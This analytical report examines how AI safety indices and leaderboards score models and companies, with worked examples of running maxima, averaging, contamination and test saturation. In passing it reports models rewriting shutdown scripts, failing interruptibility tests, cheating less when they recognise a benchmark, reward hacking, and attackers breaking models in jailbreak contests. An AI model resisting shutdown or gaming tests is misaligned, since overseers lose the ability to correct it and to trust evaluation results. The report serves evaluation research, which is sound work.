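Some of the attacks come from public contests in which Gray Swan pays people who break the models. In a contest from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants broke a model, but they averaged 133 successes each, so the overall success rate is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

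Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the subject. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* advertises attack testing and security software to businesses and to the frontier labs whose models it tracks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers those labs findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document that describes a new model. Alarming results could attract customers, but Gray Swan could lose a lab's business by publishing harsh results about it. The tracker's change log for 2 December lists a Nemotron result labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet", and Cygnet is a Gray Swan product. If the company scores models running with its own protection, readers should know which results those are. The tracker's independence policy and its way to report errors help, but private test questions make any bias harder for outsiders to detect.

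*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) appears to describe the same tracker. The article reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

ForesightSafety Bench also covers a wide range of hazards, including manipulation, environmental harm and catastrophic risks, along with uses of AI in fields such as health care and finance. According to Intelligibberish's blog post *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), researchers used it to test 22 models with both plain requests and jailbreaks. The post reports that GPT-5.2 broke the rules in 100% of the tests of whether people can safely interrupt an agent. This rate is probably not directly comparable to the 40% of cases in which DeepSeek's unguarded model rewrote shutdown scripts, because the tests differ.

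### Trends without a ranking

The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't compare models or developers by name. For each kind of task, it mainly plots the highest score reached by any model released up to a given date, so if three successive models score 40, 55 and 35, the line rises from 40 to 55 and stays there.

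A running maximum suits questions about capability, because an attacker can keep using last year's best model after a weaker one comes out. The length of cyber tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every eight months, nearly tripling each year. Success on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But a running maximum can't fall, so it would never show that developers had made their newer models less capable of something dangerous.

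A running maximum suits safeguards less well, because attackers look for the weakest ones. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the quality of safeguards varies between models and that its testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. It doesn't name the models, so readers can't match these results with the capability trends or tell whether the model that did best in biology also had the strongest safeguards. Concordia AI tries to answer that question with its index.

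The institute also measures uplift, the difference a model makes to the person using it, which benchmarks leave out. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

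If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 54%, not 94%, because odds are the ratio of successes to failures. That would still be a large effect. Such a study is better evidence about misuse than any multiple-choice score because it compares what people can do with and without a model. But these studies are slow and need many volunteers, so no publisher could easily run one for each of 78 models.

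The institute keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret to prevent misuse. It repeated most tasks ten times for each model and reported error bars where it could.

### Grading companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators, from test results to whistleblower protection, and sent it to seven outside experts. Each expert gave the companies letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. An A counts as 4.0 and an F as 0. The institute averaged the grades within each of six domains, then averaged the domain scores.

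| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so an expert who thinks whistleblower policy matters more than company structure can give it more weight. This avoids false precision, but nobody outside the panel can recalculate the result, and different experts could give a different grade even if the company had changed nothing.

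Company grades and model scores can differ widely, since a company with poor governance can have a model that reliably refuses harmful requests. Alibaba Cloud got an F for risk assessment, but its Qwen model had the highest average of any model on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that the experts also saw. A company's grade can also change without any change in its models. DeepSeek got an F for risk assessment based on evidence collected up to June 2026. Five months later, Concordia AI published an assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned. Because outside review is one of the indicators, that assessment could raise DeepSeek's next grade regardless of what the testers found.

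The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, because it relies mainly on what companies publish. Two of its indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, against building superintelligence. Both may be reasonable to want from a company, but they measure agreement with the institute as much as safety.

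### One number or several

The usual argument for a single number is convenience. Few people will read 78 model reports, and a journalist or minister who has only separate results will combine them anyway, probably by remembering the most striking one. If the number comes from a published formula, readers can at least criticize how the results were combined.

A combined score also makes it harder for developers to cite only their best results. In the May results from the AI Dashboard, OpenAI had the best score on three of the six tests, Anthropic on two and xAI on one. Each company could truthfully advertise a first place, and with 17 benchmarks there would be more first places to advertise.

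Averaging also reduces statistical error. If six scores have independent errors, each with a margin of 4 points, their average has a margin of about 1.6 points (4/√6), because errors in different directions partly cancel out. But the average is more informative only if the six tests measure roughly the same thing, and those on the AI Dashboard clearly don't.

GPT-5.5 did 38 points better than Grok 4.3 on honesty, and Grok did 40 points better on refusing hazardous virology questions. These differences almost cancel out in the average. But a model's honesty doesn't help someone trying to make a pathogen, and a company worried about false reports from its agents gains nothing from refusals in virology. The average doesn't show that each of them has a clear reason to prefer one of the models.

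Averages can also hide missing results. Qwen has no score for Agent Red Teaming, so its 56.3 is an average of five tests. Most models did badly on the missing test, so leaving it out makes Qwen look better by comparison. If all eight models are compared on the five tests they have in common, Qwen falls from fifth to seventh, and Grok moves ahead of GPT-5.5 into second. Qwen's index could be anywhere from 46.9 to 63.6 depending on its Agent Red Teaming score, and publishing that range would be more honest than publishing 56.3.

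Something similar happened with HELM Safety, which combines five tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 0.87 matches the mean of four of its results. The fifth, on a test of social bias, was 0.00, and including it would have reduced the average to 0.70. The zero may well come from a technical fault, in which case leaving it out was sensible, but readers can notice the omission only by checking the separate results.

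A high average over many topics can hide poor results on the dangerous ones. Qwen averaged 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, yet it answered nearly every hazardous virology question on the AI Dashboard. HELM Safety covers violence, fraud, harassment and other familiar harms, and most developers train their models to refuse such requests. Concordia AI found a similar gap in 2025 between refusals on SciKnowEval and on SOSBench. Results on other measures can also vary widely between domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards cost under $300, and as little as $24 in its weakest domain.

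Separate results are therefore a better basis for decisions about a particular danger. Combining results makes most sense within a domain, where the tests at least concern the same kind of harm. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory both combine results within domains but not across them. An average across domains is mainly useful for flagging a model that does badly nearly everywhere, as Mistral's did. It's much less useful for ranking models with different weaknesses, which include most of the leading ones.

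The main publishers compare as follows:

| Publisher | What it scores | Do safeguards count? | Does it combine results? | Test questions | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Each model in each domain | Yes | Yes, capability with safety | Many from public benchmarks | Several editions since late 2025 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Models in seven risk areas | Partly, through refusals of hazardous questions | A zone for each area in 2025 | Some public, such as CyBench | July 2025 and February 2026 |
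| Center for AI Safety | Each model as a whole | Yes | Yes, a plain average of six tests | Public and restricted | As it adds new models |
| Artificial Analysis | Each model's refusals and helpfulness | Yes | Yes, five evaluations in one index | Four public evaluations and one of its own | Live since December 2026 |
| Gray Swan | Each model on each hazard | Yes | Not on its front page | Private | As new models come out |
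| UK AI Security Institute | The frontier as a whole, without naming models | Yes, reported separately | No | Private for high-risk tasks | First edition covers models up to October 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | Companies | Yes, among 37 indicators | Yes, an average of experts' grades | Uses other groups' benchmarks | Twice a year |

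## What successive editions show

Concordia AI's first edition, for 2025 Q3, found record risk indices in all four domains. Over the previous year, the highest index had risen by these amounts:

| Domain | Rise in the highest risk index |
|---|---|
| Cyber offense | 31% |
| Biology | 38% |
| Chemistry | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

These percentages are changes in a running maximum, so each one concerns only the riskiest model up to that point. Concordia AI published them in its launch findings without the starting levels.

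Concordia AI had no earlier edition to compare with, so it must have scored older models alongside new ones and ordered them by release date. This is a good way to measure a trend because every model presumably faced the same tests. Comparing two editions is less reliable, since the publisher may have changed the tests in between, and a developer may have changed the filters around a model without renaming the model.

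### What drove the first records

In cyber offense, the top capability scores rose by 47% if the three tests count equally, but the risk record rose by only 31%. Better safeguards could explain the difference, but the most capable models and the riskiest models were probably different ones. The GPT and Claude families had low risk indices throughout, so a somewhat weaker model with poor safeguards may well have held the record, and the top capability scores are a poor guide to how fast such models were improving. If the new record holder was nonetheless 47% more capable than the old one, and the index multiplies capability by missing safety, its missing safety must have been about 11% smaller, for instance 53 points instead of 60.

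The 17% rise in the chemistry record is more surprising, because neither chemical knowledge nor refusal rates changed much that year. A single release could have caused it. Suppose every model scores 60 for chemistry capability and the least safe one scores 40 for safety. The product formula then gives a record of 36. If one developer releases a model with the same capability score but a safety score of 30, the record rises 17% to 42, even if every other developer has improved its safeguards in the meantime.

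Capability and safety scores probably both contributed to the rise in biology risk. The best models had begun to beat human experts on some tests, and most models still answered the more technical harmful questions. Concordia AI singled out Tencent's Hunyuan family for a steep rise in this domain.

The largest rise was in loss of control, where xAI's Grok family climbed sharply. Concordia AI didn't name the record holder in its launch findings, but Grok is the obvious candidate. The weakness seems to have lasted, because Grok 4.3 was still among the three least honest of the eight models on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard in May 2026. General progress would also have raised this index, since the relevant skills, such as working alone on long software tasks, were improving quickly without a matching gain in honesty.

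New records can also occur by chance, without any trend. If the scores of 40 models come from the same distribution and half of the models are new, there is a 50% chance that a new model has the highest score. New records in all four domains are stronger evidence of a trend, but not as strong as four independent records, because one capable and poorly guarded model can set several of them.

The size of the rises is harder to explain by chance. If models' indices were normally distributed with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected maximum would be about 49 among 20 models and about 52 among 40, so doubling the number of models would raise the record by only about 6%. Chance and a growing list of models could explain a fair part of the 17% rise in chemistry, but probably not most of the 50% rise in loss of control.

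Measurement error biases a running maximum upward. If ten models all have a true index of 40, and each measurement has a typical error of 3 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 44.6 on average. The publisher records that score as the maximum, and later measurements of other models can't lower it. Adjustable reasoning effort increases the bias, because a publisher that tests a model at three settings has three chances of getting an unusually high score.

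### Records, typical models and latest models

Concordia AI described three kinds of path over the year to 2025 Q3:

| Path | Families | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and low | GPT, Claude | All four |
| An early spike, then a decline | DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax | Cyber offense, biology, chemistry |
| A rapid rise | Grok | Loss of control |
| A rapid rise | Hunyuan | Biology |

Five of the seven families were therefore either stable or past their peak in the three misuse domains. Concordia AI's first conclusion at launch was that frontier risks had "risen sharply", which is true of the records but not of most of the families it described. (It named no path for some important developers, including Google, so the count might look different with all 15.)

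The declines almost certainly came from better safeguards, because these developers' newer models were generally more capable than their older ones. The spread of reasoning models during that year plausibly explains the early spikes, since a developer that adds reasoning without improving refusals gets a more capable model that is just as easy to misuse.

A made-up example with three developers shows how the choice of measure changes the story. One developer is steady, one spikes and declines, and one rises steeply at the end:

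| Quarter | Steady | Spike and decline | Late rise | Running maximum | Highest of the latest models | Median of the latest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 48 | 22 | 48 | 48 | 22 |
| 3 | 15 | 35 | 33 | 48 | 35 | 33 |
| 4 | 16 | 28 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 28 |

The running maximum doubles over the year, and the median rises by 40%. Nearly all of the increase in the running maximum comes in the second quarter, and it hardly moves in the last six months. A reader told only that it doubled in a year might expect it to keep climbing at that pace. The same could be true of Concordia AI's percentages. If the DeepSeek, Qwen or MiniMax spikes set some of the records, those records may date from early in the year.

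In the third quarter, the running maximum stays at 48, although the riskiest of the latest models scores 35. The better measure of the danger depends on whether people can still get the second-quarter model that scored 48. If its developer published the weights, attackers can keep using it and have no reason to switch to the safer successor. If it was a closed model that the developer has since shut down, the 48 describes a model that nobody can use any more.

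A running maximum over the models that are still available would handle both cases. It could fall only when a developer removed a risky model from use. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and Qwen and MiniMax have published many of theirs, so the old peaks still count for these families. Their later declines mean that a user who takes the newest version by default gets a safer model, but they offer much less protection against someone who seeks out the old one.

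If a running maximum covers only capability, as the UK AI Security Institute's does, a new record means that someone has built a more capable model. A new record in an index that combines capability and safety could mean the same thing, or that a developer with middling technology released a model that refuses almost no requests. Those two events call for different responses, so a publisher should print each record holder's capability and safety scores next to its index.

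The median has weaknesses too. It gives a model with a thousand users the same weight as one with a hundred million, and it can change when the publisher adds or drops a developer. If an edition adds five small companies with weak safeguards, the median index rises even though no existing model has changed.

The finding that GPT and Claude stayed low has some outside support, because the same two families had the lowest scores on the Center for AI Safety's index in May 2026. The two publishers use mostly different tests, so their results could have differed. Their honesty results are less independent because both use MASK.

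### Reasoning models and open weights

Reasoning models had much higher capability scores than the others but were no safer in 2025 Q3. Reasoning itself helps a model solve problems, and reasoning models also tend to be newer and to come from richer developers. Either or both of these effects could explain the higher capability scores. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off would best separate them, and this should be possible for some models because Concordia AI lists settings separately.

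The spread of reasoning models can raise an average index even if neither they nor other models become riskier. Suppose reasoning models score 70 for capability, others score 50, and both score 60 for safety. The product formula gives them indices of 28 and 20. If the share of reasoning models goes from 20% to 80%, the average index rises from 21.6 to 26.4, or 22%. Once nearly every leading model reasons, this shift can add little more to the average. Some of the rise up to 2025 Q3 may therefore have been a one-time effect.

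That edition found open-weight and closed models broadly level except on safety in biology, although most of the very best models were closed. In mid-2026, however, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* put Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 in capability but reported a wide gap in safety.

Open-weight models may have become less safe relative to closed models in the meantime, but both findings could be right even if they haven't. Two groups can have the same average safety while the best models in one are far safer than the best in the other. Concordia AI compared large groups, and its closed group included Grok as well as GPT and Claude. The Next Web compared one leading open-weight model with the best American models, which come from the two families with the best safety record.

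The gap also depends on which kind of safety is measured. On the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, GLM 5.1, an earlier version of the same model, did very badly on virology but had the second-best honesty score.

### The split in 2026 Q1

Concordia AI headlined its 2026 Q1 report *Frontier AI Risk Trends Are Splitting Apart* because misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. There were early signs of this in the first edition, which reported falling risk indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax in cyber offense, biology and chemistry, but no such decline in loss of control.

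Better safeguards don't guarantee a lower risk index. Suppose a developer's capability score rises from 60 to 75 between two editions in both a misuse domain and loss of control, and its safety score starts at 60 in both. By the product formula, both indices start at 24.

| New safety score | New risk index | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (stagnant) | 30.0 | Up 25% |
| 65 | 26.3 | Up 9% |
| 68 | 24.0 | None |
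| 75 | 18.8 | Down 22% |

The developer has to gain 8 points of safety to keep the index from rising. Misuse indices can therefore rise, fall or stay flat even when misuse safeguards are reported to be improving. Stagnant safety in loss of control is easier to interpret, because the index then rises whenever capability does, even if no developer's safeguards have weakened.

Other evidence fits the improvement on misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These frameworks describe the tests and protections a company intends to use as its models become more capable. A framework doesn't by itself make a model refuse harmful requests, but a company that has promised to test whether its model helps with biological weapons has a reason to train the model to refuse such requests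 and to filter them out before they reach it.

Developers can filter out a narrow subject such as pathogens, but they have no similar shortcut for loss of control. An agent that misreports its work may do so on any topic, and the training that makes it persistent and useful may also make it more willing to cut corners.

The split isn't inevitable, though. Among the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra did best both at resisting jailbreaks and on the reward hacking test, which Gray Swan counts under loss of control. One month of results can't confirm or refute a trend, but at least one developer has found ways to keep reward hacking rare in Gray Swan's scenarios.

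### How saturation flattens a trend and new tests break it

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. Two of the three cyber tests in Concordia AI's first edition were already nearly saturated.

The S-shaped equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores shows what saturation does to a series. Let models gain exactly one unit of ability in each edition. The old test has a difficulty of 1 and the new one a difficulty of 4, and scores on both rise with a slope of 2. The best model's scores are then:

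| Edition | Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 88 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 98 | 12 |
| 5 | 4 | 100 | 50 |

Progress is steady, but on the old test it seems to stall after the third edition. The new test shows almost no progress for three editions and then a sudden surge.

Now suppose the publisher replaces the old test in the fifth edition. If it prints the new score after the old ones, the series falls from 98 to 50, and the models seem to have lost half their ability. If it also gives the new test to the fourth edition's model, the series goes from 12 to 50, a fourfold rise. If it had kept the old test, the same two models would have shown a rise of 2%.

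Safety tests saturate as well. Developers can train against a fixed list of known jailbreaks until nearly every model resists nearly all of them. Safety scores then stay at the top of the scale, and the risk index falls toward zero. When the publisher adds stronger attacks, safety scores drop and risk indices jump, even though the models have not become easier to misuse.

Re-testing older models is the way to join the two parts of a broken series. The publisher picks some bridge models and scores them with both the old method and the new one. Suppose three of them had indices of 20, 30 and 40 under the old method and get 35, 50 and 65 under the new one. The relation is:

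new index = 1.5 × old index + 5

The publisher can now convert every earlier result, including those for models that it can no longer test. If the old record was 40 and a new model scores 78 under the new method, the record seems to have risen 95%. But the old record holder scores 65 under the new method, so the rise from better or worse models is only 20%. The change in method explains the rest:

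78/40 = (65/40) × (78/65), or 1.95 = 1.625 × 1.2

Linking editions by re-testing older models is difficult because developers withdraw closed models, leaving mostly open-weight ones to re-test. If stronger jailbreaks affect closed models differently because of their filters, a conversion based on open-weight models will be wrong for closed ones. A closed model that is still available may also have new filters, in which case the publisher is no longer testing the same system as before.

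Scores from an old test can't be converted to a new test's scale where the old test was saturated. Two models that both scored 99 on the old test might score 20 and 60 on the new one, and no formula can convert 99 into both. A publisher should therefore introduce the harder test before the old one saturates and run both for an edition or two.

### Version 2.0 and the severalfold rise

In August 2026, less than a month after version 2.0 launched, Concordia AI published a headline reporting a "severalfold" rise, with multiple models crossing a threshold. The headline doesn't give the size of the rise, name the models or mention any re-testing of older ones.

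A rise of that size would break sharply with the earlier trend. At the first edition's pace, the loss-of-control record would have taken almost three years to triple, the cyber record about four and the chemistry record seven. Only about ten months passed between the end of 2025 Q3 and the launch of version 2.0. If Concordia AI measured the severalfold rise across the two versions, either the models became riskier much faster than before or the new method accounts for a large part of it.

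The increase can be split roughly between the models and the method. If "severalfold" means fourfold, and the models kept getting riskier at the fastest pace in the first edition, 50% a year, then the models account for a factor of 1.4 over ten months and the method for the remaining factor of about 2.9. Even if the models' rate of increase had doubled to 100% a year, the method would still account for a factor of about 2.2.

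The method could easily supply that much. Adaptive jailbreaks lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points in Concordia AI's November assessment. If version 2.0 brought in attacks of similar strength, the product formula would multiply the indices as follows:

| Safety score before | Safety score after | Index multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 20 to 45 | 3.7 to 5.3 |
| 70 | 5 to 30 | 2.3 to 3.2 |
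| 60 | 0 to 20 | 2.0 to 2.5 |

Harder attacks alone could therefore produce a severalfold rise for a model that used to look safe. In that case, the largest percentage increases would be among the models that had the best safety scores under the old method. If the rise came from more capable models instead, capability scores would be up sharply while safety scores stayed about the same.

Concordia AI may instead have run the new tests on older models and compared their scores with those of newer models. The rise would then reflect a real difference, with recent models doing much better on dangerous tasks, or much worse on safety, under identical conditions. Its size would still depend on the choice of tests, as in the example where the same progress produced a 2% rise on one test and a fourfold rise on another.

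Independent measurements make a large real increase plausible, at least in cyber offense. At the pace the UK AI Security Institute measured, the cyber tasks that models can complete would become 2.4 times as long in ten months. An index that tracked task length would have more than doubled between the two versions, even with no change in method. The first edition's multiple-choice and short exploitation tests couldn't have measured such progress for much longer, because their top scores were already close to 100.

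The ceiling of 100 also means that an index can triple only if it starts at 33 or below. If the old records were higher than that, the "severalfold" rise must refer to something other than those records on the old scale. It might refer to the typical model, a family that started low, or a scale that version 2.0 introduced.

The news about the threshold is just as hard to interpret without knowing its level. A threshold is useful if the publisher fixes it in advance and ties it to a particular danger, such as a model being able to guide a novice through a whole attack. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, written with Concordia AI, has yellow and red lines of this kind, and this threshold may well be similar. But if a new method adds ten points to every index, every model that was less than ten points below the line will cross it at once. Several models crossing together could therefore reflect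 a change in method, or it could equally mean that several developers reached the same level within months of each other, which is common at the frontier.

Knowing what index version 2.0 gives to the 2025 Q3 record holder would settle most of these questions. If that model's index also rose severalfold, the change in method caused the increase, but if it barely changed, the increase came from the newer models.

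Developers have kept changing their safeguards since August. In September, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. In October, it reported that DeepSeek was working to reduce reward hacking by its agents and that Kimi had curbed cyber offense. Changes like these should lower the index for each developer's latest model in the next edition, but they can't lower the running maximum.

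## Whether the scores track real risk

A model with a higher risk index is more dangerous in practice only if three conditions hold. The tests must measure skills that would-be attackers lack and can't easily get elsewhere. The model must behave in ordinary use much as it did in the tests. And the factors the index leaves out, such as how many people use the model and how well potential targets are defended, must not be large enough to reverse the ranking.

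For misuse, a simplified formula shows where each condition comes in:

expected harm per year = N × q × u × D

Here N is the number of serious attackers who turn to the model in a year, q is the chance that they get past its safeguards, u is how much its help raises their chance of success, and D is the damage from a successful attack. An index that multiplies capability by missing safety approximates u × q but contains no information about N or D.

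If the approximation is good and D is the same for two models, indices of 20 and 17 rank them correctly unless the lower-scoring model attracts at least 18% more attackers. With indices of 60 and 6, it would have to attract ten times as many for the ranking to fail. Even with perfect tests, then, a small gap between two models would be weak evidence of which is riskier.

Loss of control may involve no attacker. N would then be the number of tasks people give the model, q the chance that it acts against their wishes during a task, and u the chance that nobody stops it in time.

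### Skills that attackers lack

Benchmarks test a model by itself, but u depends on what a person can do with it. Researchers can measure this directly with a controlled uplift study, randomly giving some people a model and others only the usual tools. The UK AI Security Institute's study of virus recovery protocols found a large effect, but its participants only had to write the instructions.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site tested whether AI models help novices do physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences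 was statistically significant. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

That range includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit, so the trial didn't show that the models were harmless. But they gave little measurable help with lab work, even though they came from the same period as the models in Concordia AI's first edition, in which four models beat experts at finding mistakes in lab protocols.

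Results on computer-based tasks were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and other organizations found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so a model's benchmark score can overstate how well a novice will do with it, though an expert might do better.

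The biology studies suggest that benchmarks indicate reasonably well how much a model can help with planning and analysis, but are a poor guide to success in a laboratory. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so a trial with current ones could find a larger effect.

Cyber offense has no laboratory stage, so a test score should be closer to what an attacker could do. Still, good test results don't guarantee that people will work better with a model. In METR's randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, although they had expected it to save them time. Those tools are long out of date, and the programmers knew the code well, unlike a novice attacking an unfamiliar system.

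Uplift studies, which compare people who have a chatbot's advice with people who don't, may miss the main change in cyber offense. An agent that can find and exploit a weakness by itself replaces much of the attacker's skill, so that comparison matters less. In that case, agent tasks such as CyBench are better evidence than an uplift study.

Publishers can fairly reply that they can use a cheap benchmark to identify the models that warrant a laboratory trial. It can also help rule out a model that scores lower on every biology test than an older model that gave people little help.

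### Contamination

If a model has seen a benchmark's answers in training, its score reflects memorization as well as skill. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions without having seen the answers, and has memorized the answers to 20% of them, chosen at random. Its expected score is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60, or 68%.

Contamination from test questions in the training data can lift a model above a more skillful one in a ranking, because it raises some models' scores more than others. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on new questions that Scale AI wrote to match a popular public test. Some model families did up to 8% worse on the new questions, while the leading models showed little sign of having memorized the old ones.

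Contamination affects the two halves of a risk index in opposite directions. Memorizing a biology test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while being trained on a published list of jailbreaks makes it look safer. Developers have a reason to cause the second error but little reason to cause the first.

Private questions such as Gray Swan's reduce the problem. The publishers of a recurring index can also write new questions after a model's training ends, but they then have to show that the new set is as hard as the old one.

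### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to address than contamination because fresh questions don't remove it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Such shifts complicate comparisons over time, since a model family's safety scores could change because its models have become better at recognizing tests.

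The usual fear is that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards. A test of two Claude models gives some support to it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put the models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior:

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
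|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the line and 7.6 times as often with it. A publisher whose tests are easy to recognize would therefore report a much larger improvement between the two versions than one whose tests are hard to recognize. The exact figures may not hold up, because the work took only a couple of days and the comparison covers a single environment. But Fable 5.2 also did almost no cheating in most of the other environments where cheating was tempting, yet exploited weak grading on an ordinary programming task about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 did.

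OpenAI researchers found an error in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents on long tasks decided to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles, and compared their decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations, so an index based on those evaluations would have made the models look more dangerous than they were.

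Hsu and Arnesen then varied what the models were told about the evaluation. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them its correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it substantially. The gap between evaluation and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, an agent that thinks an evaluator wants persistence may ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

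The two results can both be right, because they involve different models, tests and cues. But the size and direction of the error vary by model, so an index publisher can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to every model's score. Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't solve the problem either, since a model may recognize a test without changing what it does.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up that generates test sessions that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Such tests take more work than a public benchmark and cover a narrower range of situations. The other remedy is to compare tests with real use, which OpenAI has begun to do. An outside publisher usually can't do this because it doesn't have the users' conversations. But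 it can read the model's reasoning where the developer makes that available, as Concordia AI did before urging caution about DeepSeek's results on the shutdown and blackmail tests.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

A safety benchmark can also fail by measuring the wrong thing. Ren, Basart and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety examined this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning to calculate a general capability score for each of several dozen models. Then they measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on general capability. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

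Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so much of the apparent progress in truthfulness was progress in general knowledge. A developer could make a model larger and advertise its higher score as a safety improvement, which Ren, Basart and colleagues called safetywashing. Other benchmarks, including some on bias and on resisting jailbreaks, had weak or negative correlations with capability.

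Safetywashing would do peculiar damage to an index that multiplies capability by missing safety. Take the extreme case, in which a model's safety score S always equals its capability score C. The index becomes:

R = C × (1 − C/100)

| Capability and safety score | Risk index |
|---|---|
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |

Past the midpoint, every gain in capability would lower the index even if developers had done nothing about safety, so the most capable models would look the safest.

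Evidence since 2024 suggests that the main recurring indices largely measure something other than general ability. On MASK, more capable models weren't more honest. In Concordia AI's first edition, reasoning models were far more capable than others but about equally safe, which would have been very unlikely if the safety tests had mostly measured general ability. The six tests on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard also correlate only weakly with general ability.

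A model that is better at science in general can probably give more help with dangerous science, so it isn't necessarily a fault if the capability half of an index correlates with general ability. But if the correlation were nearly perfect, testing biology, chemistry and cyber offense separately would add little to a general ranking of models.

A low correlation with capability shows that a safety test measures something other than capability, but not that the test is valid. For example, a test of how often a model apologizes might be unrelated to both capability and danger.

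### Users, obstacles and defenses

The number of attackers could reverse a ranking more easily than any other factor that an index leaves out. Popular models have thousands of times as many users as obscure ones, a far larger gap than the one between their scores on most risk indices. If the same share of every model's users were malicious, popularity would largely determine which model caused the most harm.

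But if determined attackers seek out the weakest safeguards, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues, N is highest for the models with the highest indices, and including N would reinforce the ranking. This seems more plausible for patient, skilled attackers than for people who impulsively use the chatbot already on their phone. An index is therefore probably a better guide to planned attacks than to casual misuse.

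Physical obstacles matter most in biology and chemistry. In Active Site's trial, about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, whichever tools they had. An attacker also needs materials and equipment and has to avoid attracting attention. These obstacles lower the risk from every model, so they don't necessarily change how models rank within biology. But they make comparing a biology index with a cyber index misleading, because an attacker with a working exploit faces none of them.

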